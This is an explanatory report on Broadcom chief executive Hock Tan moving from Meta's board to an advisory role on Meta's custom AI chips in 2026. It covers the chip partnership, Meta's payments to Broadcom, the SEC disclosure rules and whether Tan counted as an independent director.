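# Hock Tan's move from Meta's board to adviser on its custom chips, 2026

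## What does Broadcom make for Meta, and what did they agree in April 2026?

Broadcom, an American chip company, helps Meta develop its own AI chips. On 14 April 2026 the two companies extended this partnership, with plans running through 2029, and said that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, would become an adviser to Meta on the chips. Tan had told Meta on 8 April that he would not stand for re-election to its board.

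Tan has run Broadcom since 2006, when it was called Avago. He grew up in Penang, Malaysia, studied mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and earned a business degree at Harvard. He worked in finance and management at companies including General Motors, PepsiCo and the computer maker Commodore, and in 1999 became chief executive of Integrated Circuit Systems, which made timing chips. He enlarged Avago, a chip business that had once belonged to Hewlett-Packard, by buying other companies and cutting their costs. Avago bought LSI, a maker of storage and custom chips, in 2014. Two years later it bought the better-known Broadcom Corporation for about $37 billion and took its name. In 2018 President Trump blocked its bid for Qualcomm on national security grounds. Tan then began buying software companies, the largest of which was VMware in 2023. He joined Meta's board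 in February 2024.

A board supervises a company on its shareholders' behalf. It appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, approves the largest transactions and any issue of new shares, and oversees the accounts, doing much of this through small committees. Directors do not manage the business from day to day, but each votes on what comes before the board and owes the company legal duties, including a duty to put its interests ahead of their own. Shareholders elect the directors. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, holds mostly Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while ordinary Class A shares carry one. Gioino (2026), in *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*, notes that this majority lets him elect the entire board. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, gives the more exact figure of 60.6%. Meta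 is therefore a controlled company, meaning a listed company in which one person or group holds most of the votes, and the stock exchange excuses such companies from some of its rules. Zuckerberg had enough votes to decide whether Tan was elected to the board or removed from it, however other shareholders voted.

### From specification to finished chip

Broadcom's business with Meta is mainly in two kinds of chip. Ethernet switch chips direct traffic between machines in a data centre, and custom accelerators, which Broadcom calls XPUs, are made for one customer's AI workloads. Meta's custom accelerators are called MTIA, short for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, and inference is the use of the model afterwards.

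Meta originally built the MTIA chip family to run the ranking and recommendation models behind its ads and feeds, according to *Explaining MTIA* (Rijo, 2026). These models estimate how likely a person is to respond to each post or ad they might see, and the feed ranks the candidates accordingly. The work involves many look-ups in very large tables and comparatively little arithmetic per look-up. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the general-purpose AI chip that Nvidia and AMD sell, can do it, but much of the arithmetic capacity the buyer paid for sits idle. Meta runs these models constantly for billions of people, so even a modest saving on each prediction can repay the cost of a specialized chip.

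Meta's engineers first measure what takes time when their models run. They use the results to decide how many arithmetic units the chip should have, how much memory should sit beside them, which number formats the chip must handle and how Meta's software will control it. They then write a logical design, which describes in code what every circuit does.

A factory cannot build from that description. A partner such as Broadcom first turns it into a physical layout by placing billions of transistors, routing the wires between them, and checking that signals arrive on time and that no part of the chip overheats. The partner also contributes ready-made blocks that take years to perfect, the most prized of which are the high-speed links that carry data on and off the chip. The next step is packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon and stacks of memory on a shared base with very dense wiring.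 One bad connection can ruin the whole assembly. The finished accelerators then have to work together, sometimes in tens of thousands, and Broadcom's Ethernet switches connect them. The exact division of labour differs from chip to chip. For the chips in the April agreement, Meta lists chip design, advanced packaging and networking as the areas in which Broadcom will work with its engineers.

Neither company owns a factory that can make this kind of chip. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chips on contract, as it does most of the world's advanced processors, including Nvidia's.

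If Meta changed design partners halfway through a chip, it could probably keep the logical design. The layout would be of little use, because it fits around Broadcom's links and memory connections, and another firm's blocks differ in size, power draw and behavior under test. The new partner would have to lay out the chip again, verify it again and order new masks, the patterned plates used to print circuits, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars for an advanced process. The delay would probably cost more than any of this. A custom accelerator commonly takes two years or longer to go from specification to volume production, and one that arrives a year late has to compete with a newer generation of GPUs.

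Switching design partners is easier between chip generations than during one, and big customers often keep a second partner working partly for that reason. An agreement covering several generations reduces this freedom, though how much depends on contract terms that the companies have not published. It also makes the choice of partner a strategic decision of the kind that a board considers.

### The April terms

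The agreement covers several generations of MTIA. Meta had already said it was developing and deploying four new generations within two years, for generative AI, ranking and recommendations, and it presented the Broadcom deal as a way to speed this up. The chips will use XPU, Broadcom's common platform for custom accelerators, and Broadcom's Ethernet equipment will link Meta's growing clusters. One of the chips is to use a 2-nanometre process. The figure labels a generation of manufacturing technology and no longer measures any particular part of the chip. A smaller number roughly means more transistors in the same area and more computation for the same electricity.

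The parties measure the order in gigawatts, by the electrical power the chips will draw. The first phase exceeds 1 gigawatt and is the only part the announcement calls a "commitment". The plans beyond it are less definite. Meta describes a "sustained, multi-gigawatt rollout", and Zuckerberg refers to multiple gigawatts "over time", but the announcement carries the usual warning against relying on its forward-looking statements as predictions. It gives no price or number of chips. It also announces Tan's new role, which it attributes to the scale of the partnership. As an adviser, he is to give guidance on Meta's custom chip plans and help shape its infrastructure investments.

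A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. AI companies measure planned capacity in gigawatts because electricity and grid connections often limit what they can build, and because the plan still applies if they change chips. The number of accelerators a gigawatt supports depends on how much power each one draws, including its share of the servers, switches and cooling. At 2 kilowatts each, a gigawatt supports 500,000 accelerators; at 1 kilowatt, it supports a million. These figures are illustrative, and neither company has endorsed them.

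Meta's deal with Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, offers a rough price comparison. In February 2026 Meta agreed to install 6 gigawatts of equipment with AMD processors. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, valued the deal at "double-digit billions" of dollars per gigawatt, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026). On that estimate, a gigawatt costs at least $10 billion and the whole order at least $60 billion. The same price can't be assumed for the Broadcom deal, because Su was describing AMD's chips and the computers around them, whereas Meta does part of the design of MTIA itself and may buy much of the surrounding equipment from others. Still, the estimate suggests that the first phase of the April agreement is worth billions of dollars to Broadcom, on top of what Meta was already paying it each year.

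### Other suppliers and other customers

Meta plans to use MTIA alongside the chips it buys, not to replace them. It calls this a portfolio approach, "matching the right accelerator to each workload". Nvidia remains a very large part of the portfolio, and Meta has bought millions of its GPUs, according to Rijo. The AMD order runs for five years from the second half of 2026, and its stated size is several times that of Broadcom's first phase.

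Meta also has other partners for custom work. Liu (2026), in *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google*, cites chip industry sources who expect Qualcomm and Broadcom to remain key partners. They say that Arm, the British processor designer, is also involved, and that MediaTek is Meta's clear partner among Taiwanese design houses. They also think Meta's purchases of AI chips for its data centres could soon catch up with those of Google or Amazon. The sources are unnamed people in the supply chain, and some may have an interest in exaggerating orders. If they are right, though, Meta has kept alternatives to Broadcom, which would reduce the cost of switching from one chip generation to the next.

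Broadcom also supplies Meta's competitors in AI, so Tan was responsible for supplying three of them while he was a director of Meta. Broadcom's longest-standing customer for custom accelerators is Google, whose tensor processing units (TPUs) it has helped to develop for about a decade. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also uses TPUs, and in December 2025 Tan named it as the customer behind a $10 billion order for TPU systems. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators designed by OpenAI by the end of 2029, about ten times Meta's opening commitment and on much the same timetable. All of these customers need TSMC's most advanced production lines and the same scarce memory.

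### Deployment by December 2026

The clearest technical account of a recent MTIA chip is *MTIA 300*, by Meta engineers Krishnamurthy and Bland (2026). It describes the first chip in the family that Meta optimised for training ranking and recommendation models. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging intermediate results, and a chip sits idle while it waits for data. In an ordinary server, a separate network card handles this traffic. MTIA 300 has the network hardware inside its own package, as small additional pieces of silicon, along with engines that handle communication so that the main processor can keep calculating. The design shows that the accelerator and the network have become hard to separate, so Meta might want one partner for both.

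The next chip is called Iris. In July Reuters saw an internal Meta memo that scheduled its production to start in September. According to the memo, six weeks of testing had found no major problems, trend.at's *Meta startet Produktion von neuem KI-Chip im September* (2026) reports, and Meta declined to comment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September*, reports that Meta also aimed to roughly double its computing capacity. The target was 14 gigawatts in 2027, and Meta was securing long-term supplies of memory, storage and optical equipment to reach it, according to Wang (2026), in *Meta readies Iris chip, locks in supply for push to 14 gigawatts*. Broadcom's first gigawatt is about 7% of that total, though the comparison is rough because companies do not all count the same equipment in their gigawatt figures.

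A leaked memo gave September as the planned date for starting production of Iris, but whether it began on time remains unconfirmed. In the middle of that month a later chip, MTIA 450 or Arke, was still in testing. Meta planned to put it into its data centres in 2027 together with another chip, Astrid, according to The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026). Eight months after the April announcement the programme had visibly progressed, with one chip described in print, one due in production and at least one more under test. This falls well short of showing that a gigawatt of MTIA is running, and no public figure for the capacity in operation has surfaced.

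On 26 October Meta announced that it would sell up to $95 billion of stock to pay for AI infrastructure. MarketWatch's *Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could buy Meta shares* (2026) divides this into an immediate offering of $35 billion in common and preferred stock and a later programme of up to $60 billion. Meta expected capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. Three of its chip suppliers, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, had expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of the first offering between them.

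A day later, it was public that Nvidia planned to buy $3 billion of Meta stock and AMD $1 billion. Meta had not given a figure for Broadcom, but Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares*, infers by subtraction that Broadcom would buy the remaining $1 billion. The chip companies were interested in buying at the public offering price, without a discount (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Meta, Adding It Up*). By contrast, AMD's earlier deal gave Meta a warrant, or right, to buy AMD stock at a penny a share.

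Both purchases came with wider chip agreements. Meta will use more of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs and Vera central processors, and it has adopted AMD's Helios, a rack that holds 72 GPUs. Deutscher reports that Meta will also buy more of Nvidia's Spectrum-X equipment. This matters for Broadcom because Spectrum-X is an Ethernet networking line with its own switches. The April announcement gave Broadcom's Ethernet a prominent place in Meta's clusters but did not promise that Meta would use it exclusively.

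Several people MarketWatch interviewed saw the share purchases as fairly natural. Bob Lang, who runs an options-trading service, said that the chip companies "have a vested interest" in their biggest customers' ability to raise money. Devon Coombs, who teaches finance at Santa Clara University, was more wary, saying that investors need to know how much of a supplier's reported revenue reflects independent demand and how much comes from spending supported by the suppliers' own investments. That is less of a concern here because $5 billion is under 4% of what Meta expected to spend in the year. But the purchase would make Broadcom a part-owner of its customer within months of Tan's decision to leave the board.

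It would not give Broadcom any real say at Meta. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders, shows that Zuckerberg's holding companies own about 315.8 million Class B shares, with 56.1% of the voting power. That implies some 5.6 billion votes in all. At any price above $100 a share, $1 billion buys fewer than 10 million ordinary shares, or less than 0.2% of the votes. The filing also shows that the holding companies used their majority on 20 October to approve a new class of non-voting stock, Class C, by written consent. A special committee of independent directors had recommended the plan, but Meta held no shareholder meeting and asked no other shareholder to vote. The later $60 billion programme depends on this stock, which lets Meta raise money without diluting anyone's votes, including Zuckerberg's. Some shareholders have sued to block the share plan, as Dina (2026) reported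 on 28 October in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*.

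## Why did Meta put a supplier's chief executive on its board?

Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on Meta's board, so his reasons for choosing Tan matter most. He gave them on 14 February 2024, when Meta (2024) announced that Tan and John Arnold, an energy investor, had joined the board. He said that directors with "deep expertise in silicon and energy infrastructure" would help Meta build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

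AI data centres need chips and electricity in quantities that are hard to secure. Zuckerberg had recruited Tan for his knowledge of silicon and Arnold for his knowledge of energy. Arnold had overseen natural gas trading at Enron and founded an energy hedge fund, and he chaired Grid United, a developer of long-distance, high-voltage power lines.

Zuckerberg also had a personal reason for picking Tan. The Star's *Malaysian-born Broadcom CEO, Tan Hock Eng, joins Meta’s board of directors* quotes a Facebook post in which Zuckerberg wrote that they got to know each other when Tan "informally advised" Meta on its "year of efficiency". This was Zuckerberg's name for 2023, when Meta cut thousands of jobs and thinned out its management. Tan's advice was therefore about costs, although Zuckerberg gave chips as the reason for the appointment. Tan was well known for cutting costs. Reuters' *Meta adds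 exec from key chip partner to board* cited analysts who thought Broadcom resembled a private equity portfolio run for cash flow more than an ordinary operating company, and noted that Broadcom cut about 1,300 jobs shortly after closing its $69 billion purchase of VMware.

Broadcom was already important to Meta by then. Reuters called it one of Meta's key partners in its data centres and in its effort to design its own chips. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were also designing custom chips, and Nvidia had begun to seek customers for such work, so Broadcom could expect competition for Meta's business. In his statement, Tan said he was pleased to join the board, that Meta had "an incredible role to play" in the next generation of computing, and that he looked forward to working on its "technology and business journey". He did not mention Broadcom's work for Meta or the competition for it.

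The two appointments brought the board to 11 members, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). One of the 11, Meta's former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg, planned to leave in May.

### What Meta paid Broadcom

The size of Meta's payments to Broadcom became public because Tan sat on Meta's board. US-listed companies must disclose related-party transactions, which are deals with their insiders or with businesses in which those insiders have a material interest. Meta's purchases from Broadcom fell under that rule once Broadcom's chief executive was a Meta director.

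When Meta appointed Tan, it disclosed its 2023 payments to Broadcom in a Form 8-K, a report that listed companies file within days of certain events. A summary of the form by Moomoo, a share-trading app, gives the amount as about $500.4 million. Deka (2024), in *Meta paid about $500 million to Broadcom for components in 2023*, and BNN Bloomberg report much the same figure. For 2024, *Hock Tan*, a profile of him as a Meta director by the data service Fintool, puts the payments at about $987 million. The 2025 figure comes directly from Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), which shareholders receive before the annual meeting.

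| Year | Meta's payments to Broadcom | Growth on previous year | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $500.4 million | no 2022 figure | Moomoo's summary of Meta's Form 8-K |
| 2024 | about $987 million | about 97% | Fintool's profile of Tan |
| 2025 | about $2.3 billion | about 133% | Meta's 2026 proxy statement |

The 2024 figure is the least well supported because it comes from a single secondary source, but an error in it would change only how much of the growth fell in each of the two years. Over the whole period, the payments grew to about 4.6 times their 2023 level, while Meta's revenue rose by 49%.

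The 2025 total covers Broadcom components, which Meta buys "directly and indirectly", and services such as design, development and engineering, for which it pays Broadcom directly. In an indirect purchase, a manufacturer probably buys a Broadcom chip and builds it into equipment for Meta. Reports of the 2023 figure describe the same mix, so the first and last years of the series look comparable.

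Neither category lists custom accelerators separately. Components include the Ethernet switch chips that Meta needs even in data centres that use Nvidia's GPUs, and may also include finished MTIA chips. The services probably relate largely to MTIA, but Meta does not say how much they cost. Spending on the same chip could count as services while it is being designed and as components once production starts. The jump in 2025 could therefore reflect more MTIA chips, more networking equipment for other companies' chips, or both.

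Meta was a fairly small customer of Broadcom's AI chip business, but its spending with Broadcom was growing about twice as fast as that business as a whole. Broadcom's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) reports AI semiconductor revenue of $20.2 billion for the fiscal year that ended in early November 2025, up 65%, and credits the increase to custom accelerators. Even if everything Meta bought from Broadcom in 2025 had counted as AI semiconductors, it would have made up only about 11% of that revenue.

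These figures can't show whether Tan's board seat won Broadcom any orders. Meta was already paying Broadcom half a billion dollars a year before he joined, and the later growth came while Meta and its rivals were building AI data centres as fast as they could.

### Tan's work and pay as a director

Tan's committee work had little to do with chips. He and Arnold joined the audit and risk oversight committee when they were appointed. It oversaw Meta's accounts, internal controls, cybersecurity and tax policies, and reviewed related-party transactions. In June 2025 the board replaced it and a separate privacy committee with an audit and privacy committee and a risk and strategy committee.

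Tan served on the new audit and privacy committee and was still a member in April 2026. Its only other members were Nancy Killefer, the chair and a former McKinsey partner, and Tracey Travis, a former finance chief of Estée Lauder. The committee oversaw the accounts, the privacy programme Meta runs under a Federal Trade Commission order, and related-party transactions. Under Meta's policy, either Tan had to step aside when the committee reviewed deals with Broadcom, or another committee had to review them.

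Meta's risk and strategy committee handled technology and strategic partnerships, but the company's 2026 proxy statement mentions Tan only as a member of the audit and privacy committees. If Meta drew on his knowledge of chips, it presumably did so at full board meetings or in private conversation. This arrangement made some sense, because a committee that assessed chip partnerships would have had to discuss Broadcom and its competitors.

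Meta does not publish each director's exact attendance. According to Fintool, the board met 12 times in 2024 and the audit committee 15 times, and every director attended at least 75% of the meetings they were expected at. In 2025 the board met eight times, the old audit committee six times and the new one five times. Meta names two directors who attended less than 75% of their meetings that year, and Tan is not one of them. If he belonged to each audit committee for as long as it existed that year, he attended at least 15 of 19 board and audit committee meetings.

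| Year | Cash | Stock, valued when granted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $101,731 | $1,825,009 | $1,926,740 |
| 2025 | $122,000 | $421,272 | $543,272 |

The 2024 amounts come from Fintool and the 2025 amounts from Meta. The stock grants are restricted stock units, which vest, or turn into shares, over time if the director stays on the board. Tan's first-year pay looks generous because Meta gives each new outside director a one-time $1 million grant, which vests over about four years, on top of the usual annual grant. Part of the one-time grant had not vested when he decided to leave. In 2025 he received the same 600 units as nearly every other outside director, so nothing in his pay suggests special treatment.

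At least $8,000 of Tan's cash pay for 2025 came from something other than the standard fees and payments for extra meetings. The standard fees for sitting on the board and the audit committee come to $70,000. Meta adds $4,000 for each board or committee meeting after the fourth, but perfect attendance would have earned him no more than $44,000 this way, counting the old and new audit committees as one. The reported totals also include fees for temporary committees, so Tan probably sat on one, though the pay table does not identify it.

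### How Broadcom described the seat

Broadcom told its own shareholders much less. Its March 2026 proxy statement mentions Tan's position at Meta in one sentence of his biography. The section on related-party transactions adds only that Broadcom sometimes buys from or sells to entities with ties to its directors or managers. It describes these dealings as ordinary business on arm's-length terms, meaning terms that unconnected companies would accept. The section doesn't name Meta or give an amount, so Broadcom shareholders had to look in Meta's filings to find out how much Meta was spending with Broadcom.

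US disclosure rules probably explain the difference. Tan had a material interest in Broadcom's sales to Meta because he ran Broadcom, so the rules applied to Meta's disclosures. In Broadcom's disclosures he counted as a director of a customer, and the rules do not generally treat a board seat alone as a material interest. Broadcom's shareholders also had reason to care, because their chief executive owed legal duties to a large customer while Broadcom was negotiating with it.

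Broadcom's rule on outside boards was meant to protect directors' time. Under it, a director who runs a public company should sit on no more than three public boards, including Broadcom's, and Tan sat on two. No Meta executive sat on Broadcom's board in fiscal 2025.

### The case for the appointment and the objections to it

Meta's board lacked someone who knew the chip business. Apart from Zuckerberg and Arnold, Tan's colleagues in February 2024 came from payments, venture capital, file storage, consulting, law, cosmetics, food delivery and Meta itself. None was known for running a chip company, whereas Tan had run chip companies for most of the previous 25 years. Meta was preparing to deploy its own AI chips, and directors without this experience would have found it hard to tell whether management's schedules and budgets were realistic.

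Meta could have looked for a retired chip executive with no supply contract. That person would have understood how chips are designed and why they run late, but would probably have known less about current products, prices and factory capacity. Tan had up-to-date knowledge of these because he was selling chips, but Broadcom and Meta also had to bargain over them. The choice depended on how much Meta valued that extra knowledge, which Zuckerberg did not address in his statement or his post.

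Public objections from the time are hard to find. Reuters put the supply relationship in its headline and reported the payments, but neither it nor The Star quoted a critic. Fintool's later profile, which covers the 2024 payments, lists their size among its "red flags" as a source of "perceived conflicts" that needed continued monitoring. It also says the board's finding that Tan was independent and its review procedures partly reduced the concern. This is a data service's assessment and doesn't show that any shareholder complained.

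The objection is serious even if no prominent critic has raised it. Tan's personal wealth depended far more on Broadcom than on Meta. In April 2026 he held 3,162 Meta shares, including some he was about to receive, worth about $2.1 million at the end-of-2025 price. In February he held about 908,000 Broadcom shares, worth more than $300 million based on the company's reported market value of $1.7 trillion. A director's legal duty to Meta does not depend on how much Meta stock they own, but Tan's holdings gave him a much stronger financial reason to care about Broadcom's profits.

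Broadcom also dominated the related-party transactions that Tan's committee was responsible for reviewing. The other deals for which Meta gives a figure in the related-party section of its 2026 proxy statement total about $20 million, less than 1% of what Broadcom received. They are mainly one relative's pay and the use of executives' private aircraft. The conflict grew as Meta's payments to Broadcom rose. The latest annual total was about $500 million when the board first elected Tan. It had nearly doubled by the time the board nominated him again in spring 2025, and it passed $2 billion that year.

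## What did the companies disclose about his departure, and when?

The only public reason Meta gave for Tan's departure was the size of the chip deal, which it cited in the announcement of 14 April 2026. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed the same day, reported only that he had decided not to stand for re-election and would stay until the annual meeting. Two days later, Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) described him as retiring. The meeting took place on 27 May, and Meta reported the votes in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed on 29 May.

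| Date in 2026 | Event or document | Meta's words about Tan | Reason | Adviser role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Tan gives notice | – | – | – |
| 14 April | Form 8-K | "decision not to stand for re-election" | none | no mention |
| 14 April | Announcement of the chip deal | "will transition off of Meta's Board of Directors" | "the scale of this expanded partnership" | announced |
| 16 April | Proxy statement | "retiring from our board" | none | no mention alongside his retirement |
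| 27 May | Annual meeting, where Tan's term ends | – | – | – |
| 29 May | Form 8-K on the votes | none | none | no mention |

These descriptions are compatible. Boards commonly use "retiring" to mean leaving at the end of a term, and Tan was not retiring from Broadcom. But a shareholder who read only the passages about his departure in the two April filings would not have learned why he was leaving or that he would keep working with Meta.

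### What Meta had to report

Meta reported Tan's decision on Form 8-K of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Item 5.02 of the form covers the arrival and departure of directors and senior executives. Meta used paragraph (b), which applies to directors who retire, resign or refuse to stand for re-election. "Refuse" here includes any decision not to stand. The SEC's *Current Report*, the official text of the form, requires a company using this paragraph to disclose only that the event happened and when.

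A company must file a Form 8-K when a director gives notice of a decision to leave. Under SEC staff guidance (2017), the notice need not be in writing, and it counts even if the director attaches conditions. Discussing or considering a departure does not trigger the duty, so Tan and Meta could have talked about his leaving for months before 8 April without having to tell shareholders. It can be hard to tell a discussion from a decision, and Mondaq's *SEC Staff Comments on Director Resignation Form 8-K Timeliness* describes an exchange in which SEC staff questioned whether a company had reported a resignation on time.

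Tan gave notice on Wednesday 8 April, and Meta filed its disclosure on Tuesday 14 April. That was the last day allowed, because a company has four business days to file after a director gives notice, counting from the next day.

Under paragraph (a) of the same item, a company must explain a director's departure if the director was removed for cause or left because of a disagreement, known to an executive officer, over the company's operations, policies or practices. If there was a disagreement, the company must describe what happened and file any letter the director wrote about it. It must also give the director a chance to respond in writing, and file any response.

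By using paragraph (b), Meta indicated that its executives knew of no such disagreement behind Tan's decision. Outsiders can't check this. Still, the lack of a stated reason is not suspicious in itself, because paragraph (b) would also have been the right one to use if Tan and Meta had agreed that the head of such a large supplier should not sit on the board.

The rules also help explain why the Form 8-K omits the chip deal. Item 1.01 requires companies to report material agreements, but generally only those outside the ordinary course of business. *How to Read an 8-K*, a guide from the SEC's investor education office, gives the example of a retail chain, which would not normally have to report leasing another shop. Meta already bought chips and design work from Broadcom, so it probably treated the expanded partnership as ordinary business, despite its size.

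An Item 1.01 report would have told shareholders much more, because Meta would have had to give the date of the agreement, summarise its material terms and describe any other material relationship with Broadcom, presumably including Tan's board seat. Meta could also have voluntarily included the chip deal and the adviser role in the Form 8-K, under an item for other events, but it published them on its news site.

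Item 5.02 also did not require Meta to report Tan's new job. It covers the appointment and pay arrangements of directors and certain senior executives, and an outside adviser is normally neither.

### Whether the deal caused the departure

Meta's announcement is the best evidence that Tan's change of role was linked to the Broadcom deal. Meta wrote that he would leave the board and become an adviser "given the scale of this expanded partnership", but did not explain why a bigger partnership made the board seat less suitable. A conflict of interest is an obvious possible reason, since Broadcom expected to sell Meta far more than before, but Meta did not mention one. Neither Tan nor Zuckerberg comments on the change of role in the remarks quoted in the announcement.

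The matching dates are weaker evidence. The deadline for reporting Tan's notice fell on the day of the deal, which is consistent with a plan to announce both together. If he had given notice a week earlier, Meta would have had to report his departure before it announced the deal, and investors would have had to guess at the reason. Since private discussions don't trigger the reporting deadline, Tan and Meta could have timed the formal notice to suit the announcement.

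The board's annual calendar explains the date equally well. Meta's nominating committee must recommend each candidate before the board can nominate them, and the company published its final list on 16 April. A director planning to leave at the 2026 meeting had good reason to say so by then, whatever was happening with Broadcom.

Tracey Travis, who served with Tan on the audit and privacy committee, gave notice on the same day. Meta reported both decisions in one sentence of the Form 8-K, without giving a reason for hers or connecting it to the chip deal. A news report on the website of WDEZ, a US radio station, also treated her departure as a separate matter and noted that she had been a director since 2020. Her notice makes it more likely that 8 April was simply a convenient date for directors who were leaving.

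Meta and Broadcom announced their deal without saying when they settled its terms, which would be a more useful date. Companies don't usually negotiate a deal for several generations of chips in six days, so Tan almost certainly knew on 8 April that a large deal was likely. The deal plausibly influenced his decision, but the dates don't show whether he would have stayed without it.

The Form 8-K also does not show who first proposed Tan's departure. According to the SEC guidance, a company does not have to file the form if it decides by itself not to renominate a director, but it does if the director says they won't stand for reelection, even if the company never offered to nominate them. Meta's reference to Tan's "decision" would be accurate whether he made up his mind alone or Meta first suggested that he go.

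### From the announcement to the annual meeting

Meta's announcement gave no date for Tan's change of role, so a reader might have thought he had already left the board. According to the Form 8-K, he and Travis would serve until the annual meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026) also reported that he would leave when his term expired at the meeting. He remained a director for 43 days after the deal became public.

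Tan gained a little Meta stock by staying on the board. OPI Insider, a site that tracks insiders' share dealings, reproduces the terms of one of his grants, apparently the one-time award he received on joining. The grant vests in sixteen quarterly instalments from 15 May 2024, as long as he continues to serve. On that schedule, the ninth instalment vested on 15 May 2026, twelve days before the meeting. If the grant was initially worth $1 million, each instalment was worth about $62,500 at the original share price, which is unlikely to have affected his plans.

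The proxy statement opens with a letter from Zuckerberg thanking Tan, Travis and Dina Powell McCormick for their service on the board. Meta lists Powell McCormick as a director during 2025, then an adviser, and from 2026 its president and vice chairman. The letter describes her new management job but does not mention Tan's new advisory role, which Meta had announced two days earlier. The company's biographies record past advisory work, including that of current directors Patrick Collison and Charles Songhurst, but they cover only board candidates and executive officers, and Tan was neither.

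The related-party section of the proxy statement covers transactions since the start of 2025, including Meta's payments to Broadcom that year, but does not mention the expanded partnership. Meta also states, in standard legal wording, that nothing on its websites, including its news site, forms part of the proxy statement. As a result, the only stated reason for Tan's departure was outside the document that shareholders received before voting.

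Meta cut its board from fourteen seats to twelve, effective at the annual meeting, and nominated the twelve remaining directors without replacing the two who were leaving. That left the board without a chip executive. Meta could still consult Tan as an adviser, and its board can change the number of seats again by resolution.

Shareholders elected all twelve candidates at the online meeting on 27 May. Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) records that Meta acknowledged the service of Tan and Travis, who retired that day. Meta reported the votes two business days later, within the four-business-day deadline.

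Tan was not a candidate, so the results don't measure what shareholders thought of his ties to Broadcom. Votes on other directors suggest what a vote on him might have revealed. Meta reports that shareholders withheld about 859 million votes from John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor. That was 17% of the votes cast on his election. If every Class B share at the meeting supported him, holders of ordinary Class A shares withheld about 56% of their votes. Elkann had missed more than a quarter of his board and committee meetings in 2025, which may explain part of the opposition. On the same assumption, Class A holders withheld only about 3% of their votes from John Arnold, who had joined the board alongside Tan.

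A vote on Tan would have let ordinary shareholders show disapproval soon after they learned how much Meta had paid Broadcom in 2025, though it would not have removed him because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes. There is no evidence that Tan left to avoid the vote.

None of the ten shareholder proposals on the ballot dealt with suppliers or directors' conflicts of interest, and all of them failed. A proposal to change the share structure that gives Zuckerberg control won 26% of the votes. If every Class B share opposed it, it won about 85% of the Class A votes.

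### What the companies left undisclosed

Several facts that would help explain the move are missing from the announcement and from what Meta reported about Tan in its April filings:

- when Tan and Meta first discussed his leaving, and who raised it
- whether the chip agreement required him to leave the board
- when the companies signed that agreement
- whether his advisory work began in April or only after the May meeting
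- how long it will last, whether Meta pays him for it and what confidential information he receives

It is also unclear whether Tan lost the stock that had not vested when he left the board. On the schedule above, seven of the sixteen instalments remained, worth about $437,500 at the original share price. The grant depends on "continued service", and some companies count advisory work as service. If Meta does, Tan could keep receiving shares without a new pay agreement; otherwise, he would normally have lost the unvested shares when his term ended.

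Meta could file a written adviser agreement as an exhibit to one of its quarterly reports if it considered the agreement material. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) covers the quarter that ended on 31 March, before the announcement. Under the SEC's guidance, a company that signed a material contract in early April and did not attach it to a Form 8-K should file it with its second-quarter report. Meta (2026) announced its results for that quarter on 29 July. No adviser agreement with Tan has come to public attention, and it is unconfirmed whether a written one exists.

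## Did Tan count as an independent director?

Meta's board classed Tan as an independent director, meaning one with no compromising tie to the company under the stock exchange's tests. The rules of Nasdaq, where Meta's shares trade, allowed this because Meta's payments to Broadcom were below the limit above which a board cannot class a director as independent. The payments were above the New York Stock Exchange's limit, and they were growing fast enough that they might soon have passed Nasdaq's too.

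### The board's finding

Each year Meta's compensation, nominating and governance committee reviews the outside ties of every non-employee director and makes a recommendation to the full board, which decides who is independent. In April 2026 the board found all 13 non-employee directors independent.

Meta's board considered the company's transactions with Broadcom and, "after taking into account all relevant facts and circumstances", determined that they did not interfere with Tan's independent judgment. Meta does not list those facts and circumstances. The board had reached the same conclusion a year earlier, according to Fintool, when Meta's latest annual payments to Broadcom were less than half as large.

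Meta gives more detail about some smaller ties. Six other directors hold senior posts at companies that advertise on its services, and Meta notes that these companies buy their ads on standard terms, including through competitive auctions. Meta also paid three of the six companies for services, also on standard terms. A director has little chance to influence a deal when everyone gets the same terms. Meta does not say its deals with Broadcom are on standard terms, and a supplier that designs a chip for one customer usually has to negotiate the price, the schedule and the rights to the design.

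The longest explanation concerns Robert Kimmitt, Meta's lead independent director, who is also senior international counsel at WilmerHale, a law firm that represents Meta. Meta's fees made up less than 4% of the firm's revenue in 2025. *Meta’s Fees to WilmerHale Tick Up During Busy Litigation Year* (Hutchinson, 2026) estimates them at $48.3 million to $64.4 million, with the lower figure assuming that they were at least 3% of revenue. Meta had paid the firm more in some earlier years, including $75 million in 2022.

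Meta's payments to Broadcom in 2025 came to 3.6% of Broadcom's revenue, and WilmerHale got about the same share of its revenue from Meta. In dollars, Broadcom received roughly 36 to 48 times as much as WilmerHale.

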